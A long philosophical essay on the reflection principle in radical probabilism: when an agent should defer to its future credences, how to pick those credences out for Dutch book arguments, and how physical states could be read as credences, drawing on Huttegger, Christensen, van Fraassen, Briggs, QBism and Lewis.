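None of this specifies what happens between today and tomorrow. Skyrms and the philosopher Simon Huttegger regard that as a strength, because a theory of learning for Jeffrey's agents can't assume they can state what they learned. Huttegger describes the situation as a black box, in which an agent is about to change its credence in response to some unspecified learning experience. In his chapter *Radical Probabilism*, which shares its title with Demski's essay, he uses reflection and the martingale condition to define when such a process updates consistently on new information, even if no observational proposition expresses that information.

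But a blow to the head can also change an agent's credences. In his next chapter, *Reflection* (2017), Huttegger concedes that making present beliefs fit future ones would be unwise in many cases, and observes that in all of them something other than learning affects the change. He therefore restricts the reflection principle to learning events. That restriction has content only if we can identify learning events without checking whether reflection holds.

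Huttegger uses the value of free information to identify genuine learning experiences. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that, under standard decision theory, an agent that learns by conditionalization never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. It expects to do better if the information might improve its choice. In *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, Huttegger (2014) turns this theorem into a test that a genuine learning experience must pass. The experience can't lead an agent to make foreseeably worse decisions than it could have made before.

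Suppose a shopper can buy a piece of cloth for £8, with no refunds. It will be worth £10 to them if it matches the curtains at home and nothing if it doesn't. Their credence in a match is 0.7, so buying has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 8 = -1$, an expected loss of £1. If they have to decide now, they should not buy the cloth, since not buying has a value of £0.

Now suppose the shopper can first take a sample home and look. They think the look is equally likely to leave their credence in a match at 0.9 or 0.5. They also trust the result, so their current credence in a match is 0.9 conditional on the first outcome and 0.5 conditional on the second. They will buy at 0.9, with an expected gain of £1, but not at 0.5, so the look is worth half of £1, or 50p, to them today.

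A pill could also leave the shopper at 0.9 or 0.5, depending on a coin toss unrelated to the cloth or curtains. At 0.9 they will buy, as before. But by their present credences the chance of a match is still only 0.7, so buying has an expected loss of £1. Since this will happen half the time, they should be willing to pay up to 50p not to take the pill before deciding. A pill that always leaves them at 0.9 is worse, because the expected loss is then the full £1.

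| | Expected future credence | Chance of a match if credence becomes 0.9 | Value of deciding afterwards | Expected squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the sample | 0.70 | 0.90 | +£0.50 | 0.17 |
| Coin-toss pill | 0.70 | 0.70 | −£0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pill that always gives 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −£1.00 | 0.25 |

The coin-toss pill satisfies the martingale condition for this proposition, but it violates reflection and fails the value test. The same reasoning applies generally. Suppose an agent's credence in X, given that its future credence will be $r$, is some different number $s$. Suppose also that the agent will be offered a bet on X at a price between $s$ and $r$, but only if its future credence turns out to be $r$. (If $s$ is higher than $r$, the bet is against X.) The agent foresees that it will accept, and today it regards that as a mistake. So if an episode never leads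 to foreseeably worse decisions in any decision problem, the agent's credences about that episode must satisfy reflection.

The last column of the table illustrates another of Huttegger's arguments, which uses accuracy instead of bets or decisions. The error of a credence is its squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. The shopper's present credence of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.21. The shopper expects looking to reduce this error and taking either pill to increase it. For an agent that wants to minimise this error, the best credence to have in any situation where it will have credence $r$ is its present credence conditional on that situation. Reflection requires this conditional credence to be $r$. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) uses measure theory to extend the betting and value arguments to infinitely many possibilities.

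The value test relies on the agent's present opinions about which belief changes to trust, so it can count a change as learning when that trust is misplaced. The shopper can distinguish looking at the cloth from taking the pill only because they already think that looking is a good guide to the cloth's colour and that a coin toss isn't. The tea-leaf reader from the previous section may think a market collapse is 90% likely, conditional on the leaves making them 90% confident of one. By their own credences, reading the leaves before deciding whether to sell their shares then has positive value, so the test counts it as learning, even though tea leaves are no guide to the market.

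### Drugs, sirens and forgotten breakfasts

In 1991, David Christensen argued against unrestricted reflection using an imaginary drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose you are sure that someone will slip you the drug tonight and that tomorrow you will have credence 0.99 that you can fly. Reflection requires you to have credence 0.99 now. But your credence should be close to zero, because you know the drug will make you confident without affecting your ability to fly.

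A bookie can still make money from you. Today you will sell him, for about 1p, a ticket that pays £1 if you fly tomorrow, and tomorrow you will buy it back for 99p. Believing today that you can fly wouldn't fix this, but you could protect your money without changing your present beliefs by leaving your wallet with a friend. Christensen also pointed out that a bookie can profit from a married couple who disagree, by buying from one and selling to the other, and nobody concludes that either spouse is irrational.

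Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, answers this kind of scepticism by saying that coherence over time applies to a strategy for changing beliefs, not merely to a pair of belief states. An agent with a plan for responding to evidence has such a strategy, whereas two spouses with different opinions needn't share one. This is a good defence of the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, but it doesn't help much with the drug, because believing that you can fly was never part of your strategy.

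*Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether we should also distrust David Lewis's similar argument for conditionalization if the Dutch book for reflection gives the wrong verdict in the drug case. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a test to separate good Dutch books from bad ones. She counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved, much as a set of sentences is logically inconsistent only if no interpretation makes them all true. The Dutch books for the laws of probability pass this test, the one for reflection fails, and she leaves conditionalization open. The test seems to locate the weakness well, because the bookie's 10p depends on "my credence tomorrow" referring to the price at which the agent will trade, and reinterpreting the phrase breaks that link.

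Van Fraassen himself stopped relying on Dutch books. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he compares the critics' examples to the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind and had himself tied to the mast. His new argument concerns a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 pm and revises the forecast overnight, following a manual. The manual guarantees that every possible run of overnight data will push the forecast below 20% by morning. People use the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, but the forecaster's own procedures ensure that it is too high. Van Fraassen thinks that a forecaster with professional integrity couldn't be content with this, whether or not anyone is offering bets.

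Van Fraassen draws from this the General Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's present opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may come to have. This principle is weaker than the martingale condition. The agent in the first betting example, with a credence of 0.70 and possible future credences of 0.9 and 0.3, satisfies the principle. The principle also applies to people with only vague opinions, such as that rain is roughly four times as likely as not.

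General Reflection still gives the wrong result in the drug case if we count every future opinion. If you are certain to end up with a credence of 0.99, a present credence near zero lies outside the range of your future opinions. But the argument for the principle covered only changes that follow from the forecaster's own manual, and no forecaster's manual includes a rule for believing the sirens' song. The argument therefore supports the principle only for changes of opinion that the agent endorses. Ulysses can keep his present opinions about the rocks, even if he foresees that the sirens will change them, and have himself tied up.

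Some philosophers think these cases rest on a misreading of the principle. Van Fraassen held that people who state their credences are making a commitment, not describing their minds. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, argue that a proper interpretation of reflection leaves the status of Christensen's cases open, but that the descriptive view makes better sense of the principle than van Fraassen's does. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) accepts the consensus that less-than-ideal agents shouldn't always treat their future selves as authorities, and interprets reflection as a rule about avowing beliefs. These interpretations may save the formula, but they don't settle whether someone who expects to change their mind should defer to their later belief, which an account of belief sources needs to do.

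Reflection can also fail without drugs or irrationality. Someone who ate eggs this morning is nearly certain of it today. In a year they will have forgotten, and their credence that they ate eggs on this date will be perhaps 0.2, depending on how often they eat eggs. Knowing this now gives them no reason to doubt that they ate eggs. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) keeps the original principle for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a similar backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. Roughly, if the person found out next year what they had believed today, they should adopt that belief. This is an attractive way to treat forgetting, but someone still has to decide which changes are favourable.

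### The virtuous epistemic process

Demski similarly asks an agent to trust only a virtuous epistemic process, the continuation of its own thinking. This excludes belief changes caused by drugs, and it can also exclude a switch to another person's rational beliefs. Two people can each have a perfectly rational belief sequence, $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ and $Q_1, Q_2, Q_3, \ldots$, without trusting each other's. If one person's credences switched from their own $P_3$ to the other person's $Q_4$, the combined sequence could violate reflection even though both original sequences satisfied it. Whether $Q_4$ counts as a disruption therefore depends on whose beliefs it replaces, as well as on the quality of the reasoning behind it. An agent that thinks another person is better informed about X can still choose to trust them, by satisfying the reflection formula with that person's credence in place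 of its own future credence.

A reader asked Demski whether the restriction followed from the axioms of radical probabilism or was only compatible with them. The reader wondered if a radical probabilist could have such a loose notion of virtue that they trusted whatever they came to believe next. Demski admitted to some sleight of hand, because the restriction doesn't follow from the axioms. Demski offers it as the sensible way to interpret them.

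This is why the commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* called the virtuous process a free parameter. Suppose an agent trusts whatever it will believe next and is certain that it will take Christensen's drug, which will give it credence 0.99 that it can fly tomorrow. It can satisfy reflection by adopting that credence now. Its credences then obey the laws of probability and match its expected future credences, and a bookie has no change in belief to exploit. Most people would say that this agent trusts the wrong processes, but the formalism doesn't specify which processes to trust.

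The value test doesn't remove the free parameter either. This agent expects no harm from deciding after it takes the drug, because it is already as confident as the drug will make it. The test does connect trust to choices. An agent that claims to trust a process should be willing to let it run before deciding, so an agent that would pay to decide first doesn't really trust it. The test can show that an agent's stated trust conflicts with its other opinions, but it can't determine what those opinions should be.

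Demski acknowledges that we generally think we can reach better conclusions by doing philosophy, but we have no clean specification of our own thinking and don't know exactly what would count as continuing it rather than disrupting it. Another reader pointed out that healthy thinking also depends on outside influences such as books, conversation and observation, and asked what distinguishes those from corrupting ones. A persuasive book and a drug can both change someone's mind in ways they couldn't have predicted. To treat the two differently in advance, the person needs some opinion about how each works.

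## How can an agent pick out its own future beliefs in advance?

The Dutch book for the martingale condition uses a ticket on which the agent pays out, in pounds, the credence it will have tomorrow in X. The bookie and the customer can settle a ticket on a horse race by watching the finish. To settle the credence ticket, they need some other fact that determines the payout, and they have to agree today on a description of it.

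Suppose a ticket pays "whatever credence this brain has in X at noon tomorrow". Someone could check that if there is a way to read credences off brains, which is itself a hard problem. But the description still applies if someone drugs the agent overnight or the agent has a stroke, so the agent has no general reason to match its present credence to the expected payout.

Suppose instead that the ticket pays "the credence that my good reasoning will have reached by noon tomorrow". The agent has good reason to trust that credence, but nobody knows how to identify it. If the agent goes to bed with credence 0.7 in X and wakes up with 0.3, the bookie may attribute the change to good reasoning and the agent may attribute it to a bad night's sleep. To settle the matter, they would have to work out how strongly the agent's evidence supports X, and if they could do that, they would have little need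 to examine the agent's brain.

If an agent picks out its future beliefs by a physical description, the bookie has something to check, but the description doesn't justify trusting those beliefs. A normative description does justify trust, but it doesn't identify the physical state the bookie should check.

Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, in effect choose the physical description. They apply reflection to whatever credence a person will actually have. In their example, a sober person puts the chance of an accident on the drive home at one in a hundred, but knows they will get drunk this evening and then put it at one in a million. Fuchs and Schack call these credences incoherent, but deny that the person must adopt the drunken opinion now. Reflection only reveals the conflict. The person can remove it by deciding not to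 drink, or leave it in place and give the car keys to a friend. This position is consistent and keeps the ticket checkable, but the person can no longer use reflection to decide which credence to trust.

Another difficulty with the normative description is that people can agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it counts as good reasoning. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university where every professor believes that people can choose their beliefs. The agnostic may well leave with credence 0.9 that God exists. The course may teach students to notice a kind of evidence they had been missing, ruin their standards of evidence, or do a bit of both. Even a complete record of the agnostic's brain might not settle which had happened.

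### "This brain, if undisturbed"

An obvious compromise is for the ticket to pay this brain's credence at noon, with a refund if something has disturbed the brain in the meantime. The agent then needs to satisfy only

$$P_1(X \mid P_2(X)=r \text{ and no disturbance}) = r,$$

where $P_2$ now stands for the credences of one particular brain. The agent and the bookie could write a list of disturbances (drugs, blows to the head, hypnosis, less than five hours' sleep) and ask a doctor to check it. For everyday purposes this may be good enough.

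But the list is only as good as its writers' knowledge of what impairs thinking. Coffee changes brain chemistry and may help, while a conversation with a skilled liar may do a lot of harm without showing up on any medical test. The writers could add "or anything else that damages the agent's reasoning", but then the doctor would have to judge what good reasoning is, which makes the compromise a normative description again.

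A case that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003 is a problem even for a perfect list. As Briggs retells it, monks escorting a traveller to Shangri-La choose the route by tossing a fair coin. They go through the mountains if it lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. If they go by sea, the monks replace the traveller's memories of the sea with memories of the mountains on arrival. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path the traveller is certain of being in the mountains. After arriving, the traveller will reason that they would have had these memories whichever way the coin landed, so their credence that they came through the mountains will fall to 0.5. The traveller can foresee this on the path, but it gives them no reason to doubt where they are.

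Since the coin landed heads, nobody tampers with this traveller's brain. Their memories are accurate and, on the usual view, their reasoning at Shangri-La is sound. So no refund is due, yet the traveller on the path shouldn't defer to the later credence that settles the ticket. We could exclude the case by also requiring that nothing the agent now knows has become doubtful by noon, but that depends on what it is reasonable to doubt, which the doctor can't look up either.

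### Correcting for expected error

Another approach is to accept a physical description and adjust for the chance that the brain it picks out will go wrong. Briggs begins with a principle called Qualified Reflection, which requires an agent to satisfy the reflection formula if it is certain that it will update by conditionalization and that whatever it comes to be certain of will be true. Given some idealizing assumptions, such as that the agent knows its own present credences, the principle follows from the laws of probability without any appeal to bets.

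Hardly anyone can be certain of either thing. For everyone else, Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

$$P_1(A \mid P_2(A)=r) = r - D_r.$$

The correction $D_r$ is the amount by which the agent expects a future credence of $r$ in A to exceed what its evidence will then support. To calculate it, the agent lists the things it might learn before reaching that credence. For each one, it subtracts from $r$ the credence in A that this evidence would justify by its current standards, then averages the differences.

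Suppose a magician called Persi will tell you tomorrow how a fair coin landed. You are 90% confident that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that if he says "heads" you will become certain of heads. But you now think his report has only a $0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95$ chance of being right, because half of his guesses would be correct. So $D_1 = 0.05$, and your current credence in heads, given that you will be certain of heads tomorrow, should be 0.95.

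Now suppose that Persi speaks slowly when he knows and quickly when he is guessing, but will convince you either way. He has a 0.45 chance of saying "heads" slowly, and is then always right. He has a 0.05 chance of saying it quickly, and is then right half the time. The correction is

$$D_1 = \frac{(1-1)\times 0.45 + (1-0.5)\times 0.05}{0.5} = 0.05,$$

as before. In the case of the drug that makes people think they can fly, the correction cancels the drug's whole effect and leaves the agent's present credence where it was.

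This makes the physical description much more defensible, because the agent can give a future credence exactly as much weight as it seems to deserve. But $D_r$ always equals $r$ minus the agent's present credence in A given that its future credence in A will be $r$, so the formula holds for any agent with coherent credences, including one whose trust is badly misplaced. Briggs acknowledges that the formula is just a consequence of the probability calculus and compares it to Bayes' theorem, which is useful because it breaks a difficult quantity into easier parts. The agent still has to supply those parts, such as how often Persi guesses.

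Briggs also argues that the Dutch book for conditionalization reveals incoherence, whereas the one for reflection reveals only self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, but someone who merely believes that they believe both has what Briggs calls self-doubt. They must be wrong about something, but they may have good evidence for their doubt. Similarly, a person who expects to lose money because someone is going to drug them hasn't made a mistake about probability.

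### Knowing that the believer will be me

For the Dutch book to work, the agent must have a description that picks out the right brain and must believe that this brain will be its own. Suppose a confused hospital patient is in bed 4 but doesn't know it. The patient has credence 0.7 in X and expects whoever is in bed 4 to have, on average, credence 0.6 tomorrow. A bookie who has seen the admissions list can make the same two deals as before, using a ticket that pays that patient's credence tomorrow, and be sure of keeping 10p.

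The patient, though, saw only a disagreement with a stranger, which is no sign of irrationality. Like the neurologist who could predict the shopper's updates, the bookie wins by knowing something the patient doesn't. "The patient in bed 4 will have credence 0.6" and "I will have credence 0.6" constrain the patient's present credences differently, even though the same brain makes both true.

Philosophers call the second belief self-locating, because it concerns who, where or when the believer is. Self-locating beliefs also complicate deference. On Monday, you are certain that tomorrow you will be certain that "today is Tuesday". If you applied reflection word for word, you would have to be certain on Monday that "today is Tuesday". Schwarz gives the example of two people walking along a path. The one in front phones back to say "there are strawberries here". The listener should believe that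 there are strawberries where the speaker is, but must also know that the speaker is 2 km ahead to conclude that the strawberries are 2 km further on. Someone who wants to defer to a future self also needs to know where that self is, and the future self may not know this.

In another of Arntzenius's cases, a prisoner is locked in a cell at 6 pm without a clock. The jailer has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the light in the cell will go off at midnight, and if it landed tails, the light will stay on all night. By 11:30 pm the prisoner will have lost track of the time. Suppose that, ignoring the light, they will then give probability 0.4 to its being past midnight. The light will be on, and they will take this as some evidence for tails. The probability of tails and the light being on is 0.5, and the probability of heads and the light being on is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, so their credence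 in tails will be $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. The prisoner can work all this out at 6 pm, but their credence in tails at that time should still be 0.5.

"My credence at 11:30 pm" describes a definite state of the prisoner's brain, and nothing has damaged that brain, but the prisoner won't recognize the moment when it comes. A bookie can buy a £1 ticket on tails from them for 50p and sell it back at 11:30 for 62.5p, but only with a watch. The problem disappears if the two of them bet instead on the prisoner's credence when breakfast arrives. By then the prisoner will have seen whether the light went off, so their credence in tails will be 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. It seems that a useful description of a future belief has to pick out a moment the agent will recognize when it comes.

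Fission is a harder case because there may be no single future believer to identify. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a new body, and both survivors remember the person's life. The survivors read different weather forecasts, and by noon the next day one has credence 0.9 in rain and the other has 0.5. "My credence tomorrow" doesn't pick out a single number, so a ticket that pays that amount can't be settled. But before the operation, the person can ask for one ticket on the credence of "the survivor in room 1" and another on the credence of "the survivor in room 2". The person can satisfy the reflection formula for both survivors without deciding which survivor, if either, they will be.

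### One more adviser

The philosopher Brian Hedden came to the view he calls time-slice rationality partly because of puzzles about personal identity. On this view, as far as rationality is concerned, your beliefs at two different times are no more specially related than the beliefs of two different people. Hedden would replace conditionalization with a rule about which credences your present evidence supports, and reflection with a rule to defer to anyone you take to be an expert. Your future self is then one more adviser, and usually a good one, because it will have seen everything you have seen and more. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a forum post about Arntzenius's cases, likewise treats the credences of past selves as just another source of information. If someone has interfered with your memory, you take that into account.

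This view handles fission well. To defer to the survivor in room 1, you need a description of that survivor and an opinion about how reliable they will be, and you can have both. It also makes sense of a reply to Christensen's example of the married couple whom a bookie can exploit. Fuchs and Schack argue that because the spouses share a bank account, they ought to work towards agreement, just as one person should. One could take this to mean that the loss comes from the shared account and has nothing to do with being the same person.

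But Jeffrey's constraints apply to the belief sequence of a single agent, and on Hedden's view such a sequence has no authority of its own. Briggs had already objected to a similar claim by Christensen, arguing that people need some agreement between their earlier and later selves to make inferences and carry out plans, and that the earlier and later beliefs of someone who manages them properly will fit together better than the beliefs of two strangers. This allows people to change their minds but rules out policies for doing so that seem senseless to them now.

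Weatherson (2015) replies more directly in *Memory, Belief and Time*. He uses a variant of the Shangri-La case to argue that sometimes a fact about the past is evidence you have kept, and you can reason from it directly. This contradicts an idea that fits naturally with time-slice views, that your evidence depends only on how you are now and you have to infer the past from how things currently seem. If he is right, two travellers could arrive at Shangri-La with identical brains but different evidence, because one remembers the mountains and the other has an implant. That seems hard to accept, since neither traveller could tell which of them they were. The bookie would also need to know the history of the traveller's brain, because a scan at noon wouldn't show what the evidence supports.

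### Bets that the agent can influence

The commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* who called the virtuous process a free parameter also worried that the agent might cheat. An agent gains from a low future credence if it has sold a ticket on that credence, and from a high one if it has bought the ticket. If the agent can control its future credence, there may be no single price at which it would both buy and sell. The Dutch book assumed that it would do both at a price equal to its expected future credence.

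How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. An agent that conditionalizes on true evidence can't expect to lower its credence by choosing a hostile author, because its expected credence after reading any book equals its present credence. A pill would lower it, but the agent still loses money if it then trades on the belief the pill produces. In the earlier example, the agent sold a ticket on its future credence for 60p and bought a ticket on X for 70p. If it drives its credence down to 0, it pays nothing on the credence ticket, but it will also give up the ticket on X for nothing, so it is still down 10p.

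The agent does better by lying. It can report a credence of 0, pay out nothing, and keep a ticket on X that it still values at 70p, which leaves it 60p ahead by its own estimate. To prevent this, the bookie needs a way to learn the agent's credence without relying on what the agent reports. The commenter objected that the argument shouldn't assume such access, since it is part of what a radical probabilist has to establish. The agent also needs beliefs about itself as a believer, or it can't put a price on the ticket.

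The commenter also pointed out that one kind of agent avoids these Dutch books without looking for them. This agent treats every proposition as independent of everything it might observe. If its credence in X is 0.7 today, it will be 0.7 tomorrow, whatever the agent sees. The agent satisfies reflection because it assigns zero probability to having any other credence tomorrow, and it can identify its future beliefs because they are the same as its present ones. The commenter rightly dismissed this solution as trivial. Bookies who exploit changes of mind can't exploit this agent because it never learns anything about X, but that also means it has no reason to wait for its future beliefs before making a decision. An agent that does learn would find it much harder to say in advance what its future beliefs might be.

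### A laboratory procedure

In one case from quantum physics, a learning agent seems able to pick out her possible future beliefs in advance. QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which a quantum state expresses an agent's degrees of belief about what will happen to her if she acts on a system, rather than describing the system. Fuchs and Schack, who helped develop QBism, consider an agent who plans two successive measurements. Her account of the first measurement fixes the probability of each outcome and the quantum state she will assign after that outcome. That state fixes her credences about the second measurement. So before she starts, she has a full list of the credences she might come to have and a probability for each.

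For example, a physicist is certain that a photon is vertically polarized. Quantum theory gives the probability that it will pass a filter as the squared cosine of the angle between the filter and the polarization. If she plans only to test whether the photon is vertical, her credence in "yes" is 1. Now suppose she plans to test it first at 30° from the vertical. With probability $\cos^2 30° = 0.75$ the answer will be yes, and her credence that the photon will then pass the vertical test will be 0.75. With probability 0.25 the answer will be no, and her credence will be 0.25. Reflection requires her credence now to be

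$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625.$$

Physicists often explain such averages by decoherence, a physical process in which a system interacts with its surroundings. Fuchs and Schack think reflection explains them without any such process. The average is what the physicist should use today to bet on the later test.

This seems at first to give the bookie what the earlier descriptions lacked. The outcome of the first test is a definite event, and everyone can tell from it which credence comes next. Fuchs and Schack explicitly assume that the agent can identify an event that she expects to determine her later beliefs. Given that event, she must be certain what her credence will be.

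*Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper* (DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack, 2023) describes this as the agent's commitment to use a particular state after a particular outcome. The update rule specifies how she *should* change her beliefs, not how she will, so the procedure picks out the credence she ought to have. This description is far more precise than "what my good reasoning will conclude", but it is the same kind of description, and her brain may not produce that credence. The bookie can't simply use the detector to settle the bet either, because DeBrota and colleagues hold that outcomes are personal to the agent and that the measuring apparatus counts as part of her.

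The procedure also assumes that the person who places the bets today is the one who will trade later. *Redesigning Quantum Theory* (Weiss 2026), a dissertation in the QBist tradition, makes this assumption without argument in its derivation of reflection. The derivation is another Dutch book argument, which works only if the same gambler bets from the same funds at both times. That is a fair assumption about a physicist in a laboratory, but it would beg the question in the cases of the hospital patient and the two survivors.

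Fuchs and Schack give an example in which a physicist's beliefs depart from the plan. An experimenter measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records each result as 0 or 1. His prior treats the order of the results as irrelevant, and he finds roughly equal numbers of each, so conditionalization gives a probability of about 0.5 for either result next time. Then he notices that his data match the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he becomes 99% confident that the next result will match the next digit. Fuchs and Schack argue that this isn't incoherent, because coherence constrains his earlier beliefs about his later credences, not the later credences themselves. DeBrota and colleagues likewise write that "Reflection is really all about t = 0", so it doesn't matter if an agent's eventual credence matches none of the values she had listed.

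That is a defensible account of coherence, but it doesn't help anyone settle a bet on a future credence. Suppose that before the experiment, the physicist sold a ticket that pays out according to his credence, after 4,000 photons, that the next result will match the next digit of π. If the ticket pays the credence that his procedure prescribes, he owes about 50p, and he and the buyer have been betting on a calculation. If it pays the credence he actually has, he owes 99p, and he reached that credence in a way that his procedure didn't include.

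## What makes a physical state count as a credence?

Suppose the bookie and the agent settle for a physical description, and their ticket pays an amount equal to the credence the agent's brain has in X at noon tomorrow. At noon they scan the agent's brain and get several billion numbers about neurons, none of them labelled "credence in X". Before the agent can pay out, they need a bridge principle, a rule that links physical states to credences.

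### Measuring belief by choice

In an essay he wrote in 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed identifying a person's credences by what they would choose, regardless of what is inside their head.

Suppose a person wants a concert ticket and doesn't care for its own sake whether a certain coin lands heads. If they are indifferent between a deal that gives them the ticket on heads and nothing on tails, and one that does the reverse, their credence in heads is 0.5. We can then use the coin to build a scale of value. A prize lies halfway between the concert and nothing if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing the coin for the concert. More comparisons of this kind give a number to every prize. Suppose the concert scores 10, lunch scores 6 and nothing scores 0. If the person is indifferent between lunch for certain and a deal that gives them the concert if a cloth is green and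 nothing otherwise, their credence in green is $6/10 = 0.6$.

*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) treats Ramsey's method as a solution, and still a very good one, to the problem of *measuring* partial belief. Bradley complains that decision theorists often confuse this problem with that of justifying claims about what rational belief is like. Ramsey didn't work out all the details because he thought doing so would be like calculating "to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

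Jeffrey objected that some of the deals in Ramsey's method make no sense to the person considering them. Someone who is sure that the cloth has no effect on the weather can hardly say how much they would like fine weather tomorrow if the cloth is green and a storm if it isn't. Bradley argues that Ramsey's method can be understood in a way that avoids this problem.

Another difficulty is that offering a bet can affect the event being bet on. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, call this interference. A runner has credence 0.5 that she will finish a marathon, but she would train much harder with £1,000 riding on it, so she would bet at a price that suggests a credence of 0.7. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks she would be to finish if she took the bet, which isn't the credence we wanted to measure. The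 ticket on an agent's own future credence has the same problem.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) went further and imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences at all. He can still think rain is likely, though none of his choices would reveal it. We could ask what he would choose if he came to want something, but whatever gave him desires might also change his beliefs. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a basic concept and that we shouldn't try to define it by betting or preference. They may be right about the concept, but their conclusion doesn't help the bookie decide what to look for in the scan.

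### Different numbers for the same choices

Even a complete record of someone's choices doesn't determine a unique set of degrees of belief. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences that can be represented by probabilities can also be represented by degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining beliefs with values.

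In his example, every credence $p$ becomes $b = 9p + 1$, so the scale runs from 1 to 10. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain has degree 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in no rain. To value a deal on the new scale, multiply each payoff by its degree, add the results and subtract the sum of the payoffs. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth $6.4 - 1 = 5.4$. A certain 60p is worth $0.6 \times 6.4 + 0.6 \times 4.6 - 1.2 = 5.4$, so the person is indifferent between the two, as they were with the original credences. All their other choices also stay the same.

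The difference between Zynda's scale and the usual probability scale seems like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the bookie and the agent can agree on a scale before they bet. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft by Edward Elliott, proposes an account of when two such representations amount to the same thing.

Some alternatives differ by more than a change of scale. Suppose a farmer treats 60p as the fair price for a £1 ticket on rain. If a pound is worth the same to her in any weather, her credence in rain is 0.6. But if a drought would ruin her crops and make a pound worth twice as much to her, her credence is 0.75, since $0.75 \times 1$ and $0.25 \times 2$ are in the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.4. These are different opinions about the weather, and her bets on rain fit both. *Probabilism*, a textbook chapter by Schwarz that compares measuring credence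 with measuring mass, avoids the problem at first by stipulating that the agent cares only about money. Without some such assumption about desires, betting prices don't determine credences.

### Fitting the whole person

David Lewis hoped to narrow the possibilities by using more evidence. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his body would move in any situation, and have to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis would choose the assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings that best satisfies several principles together. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that they should be roughly the ones we would have had if we had lived his life.

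This deals sensibly with the farmer, because if we know that her income depends on her crops, charity favours the reading on which she values money more in a drought. If someone proved that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires fitted all the constraints perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. But he offered this as a creed and didn't argue for it.

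Donald Davidson used similar ideas about interpretation to argue that no strict laws link the mental and the physical. In *Mental Events* (1970), he accepts that each mental event is also a physical event but denies that there are exceptionless laws of the form "whenever a brain is in state N, the person is nearly certain of rain". Suppose years of brain scans support such a law, but one morning a man whose brain is in state N plans a picnic, leaves his umbrella at home and sincerely says that it will stay dry. We would give up the claim that N is a belief in rain before we attributed to him a belief that makes no sense given everything else he thinks and does. Attributions of belief have to make a person broadly rational, and physics imposes no such requirement on brain states.

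Davidson allows rough generalizations with exceptions, so a bookie could still bet based on a scan, much as insurers rely on medical tests. But the argument suggests that we have to interpret all the states together, using some standard of rationality, rather than read credences off a scanner one state at a time.

### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, do this exactly for simple systems. They start with a machine, which has a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and input. An observer who wants to treat the machine as a reasoner adds two things:

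- A *model*, which lists some hypotheses and gives the probability $\phi(s|\theta)$ of each input $s$ if hypothesis $\theta$ is true.
- An *interpretation map*, a function that assigns to each state $y$ a probability distribution $\psi_y$ over the hypotheses.

The observer can't pair these up at will. Suppose input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$. Then the map has to satisfy

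$$\psi_{y'}(\theta) = \frac{\psi_y(\theta)\,\phi(s|\theta)}{\sum_{\eta}\psi_y(\eta)\,\phi(s|\eta)},$$

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. On the left, we let the machine run and then interpret its new state. On the right, we interpret its old state and then condition on the input by Bayes' theorem. The interpretation is consistent if the two always agree. A more general version of the condition covers hypotheses about something that changes over time, such as the position of a moving object.

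This condition doesn't involve the environment, so a machine may count as a consistent reasoner even if all its beliefs are false. That seems right, since we want to say that someone can reason well from a mistaken starting point.

The condition also doesn't apply when the denominator is zero, meaning the machine, as interpreted, was certain the input wouldn't occur. Virgo and colleagues give an example of a machine with three states: undecided between two hypotheses, certain of the first, and certain of the second. If it is certain of the first and then gets an input to which it gave probability 0, it may move to any state and still count as consistent. Its credence in the second hypothesis can therefore go from 0 to 1 in a single step, which even radical probabilism forbids.

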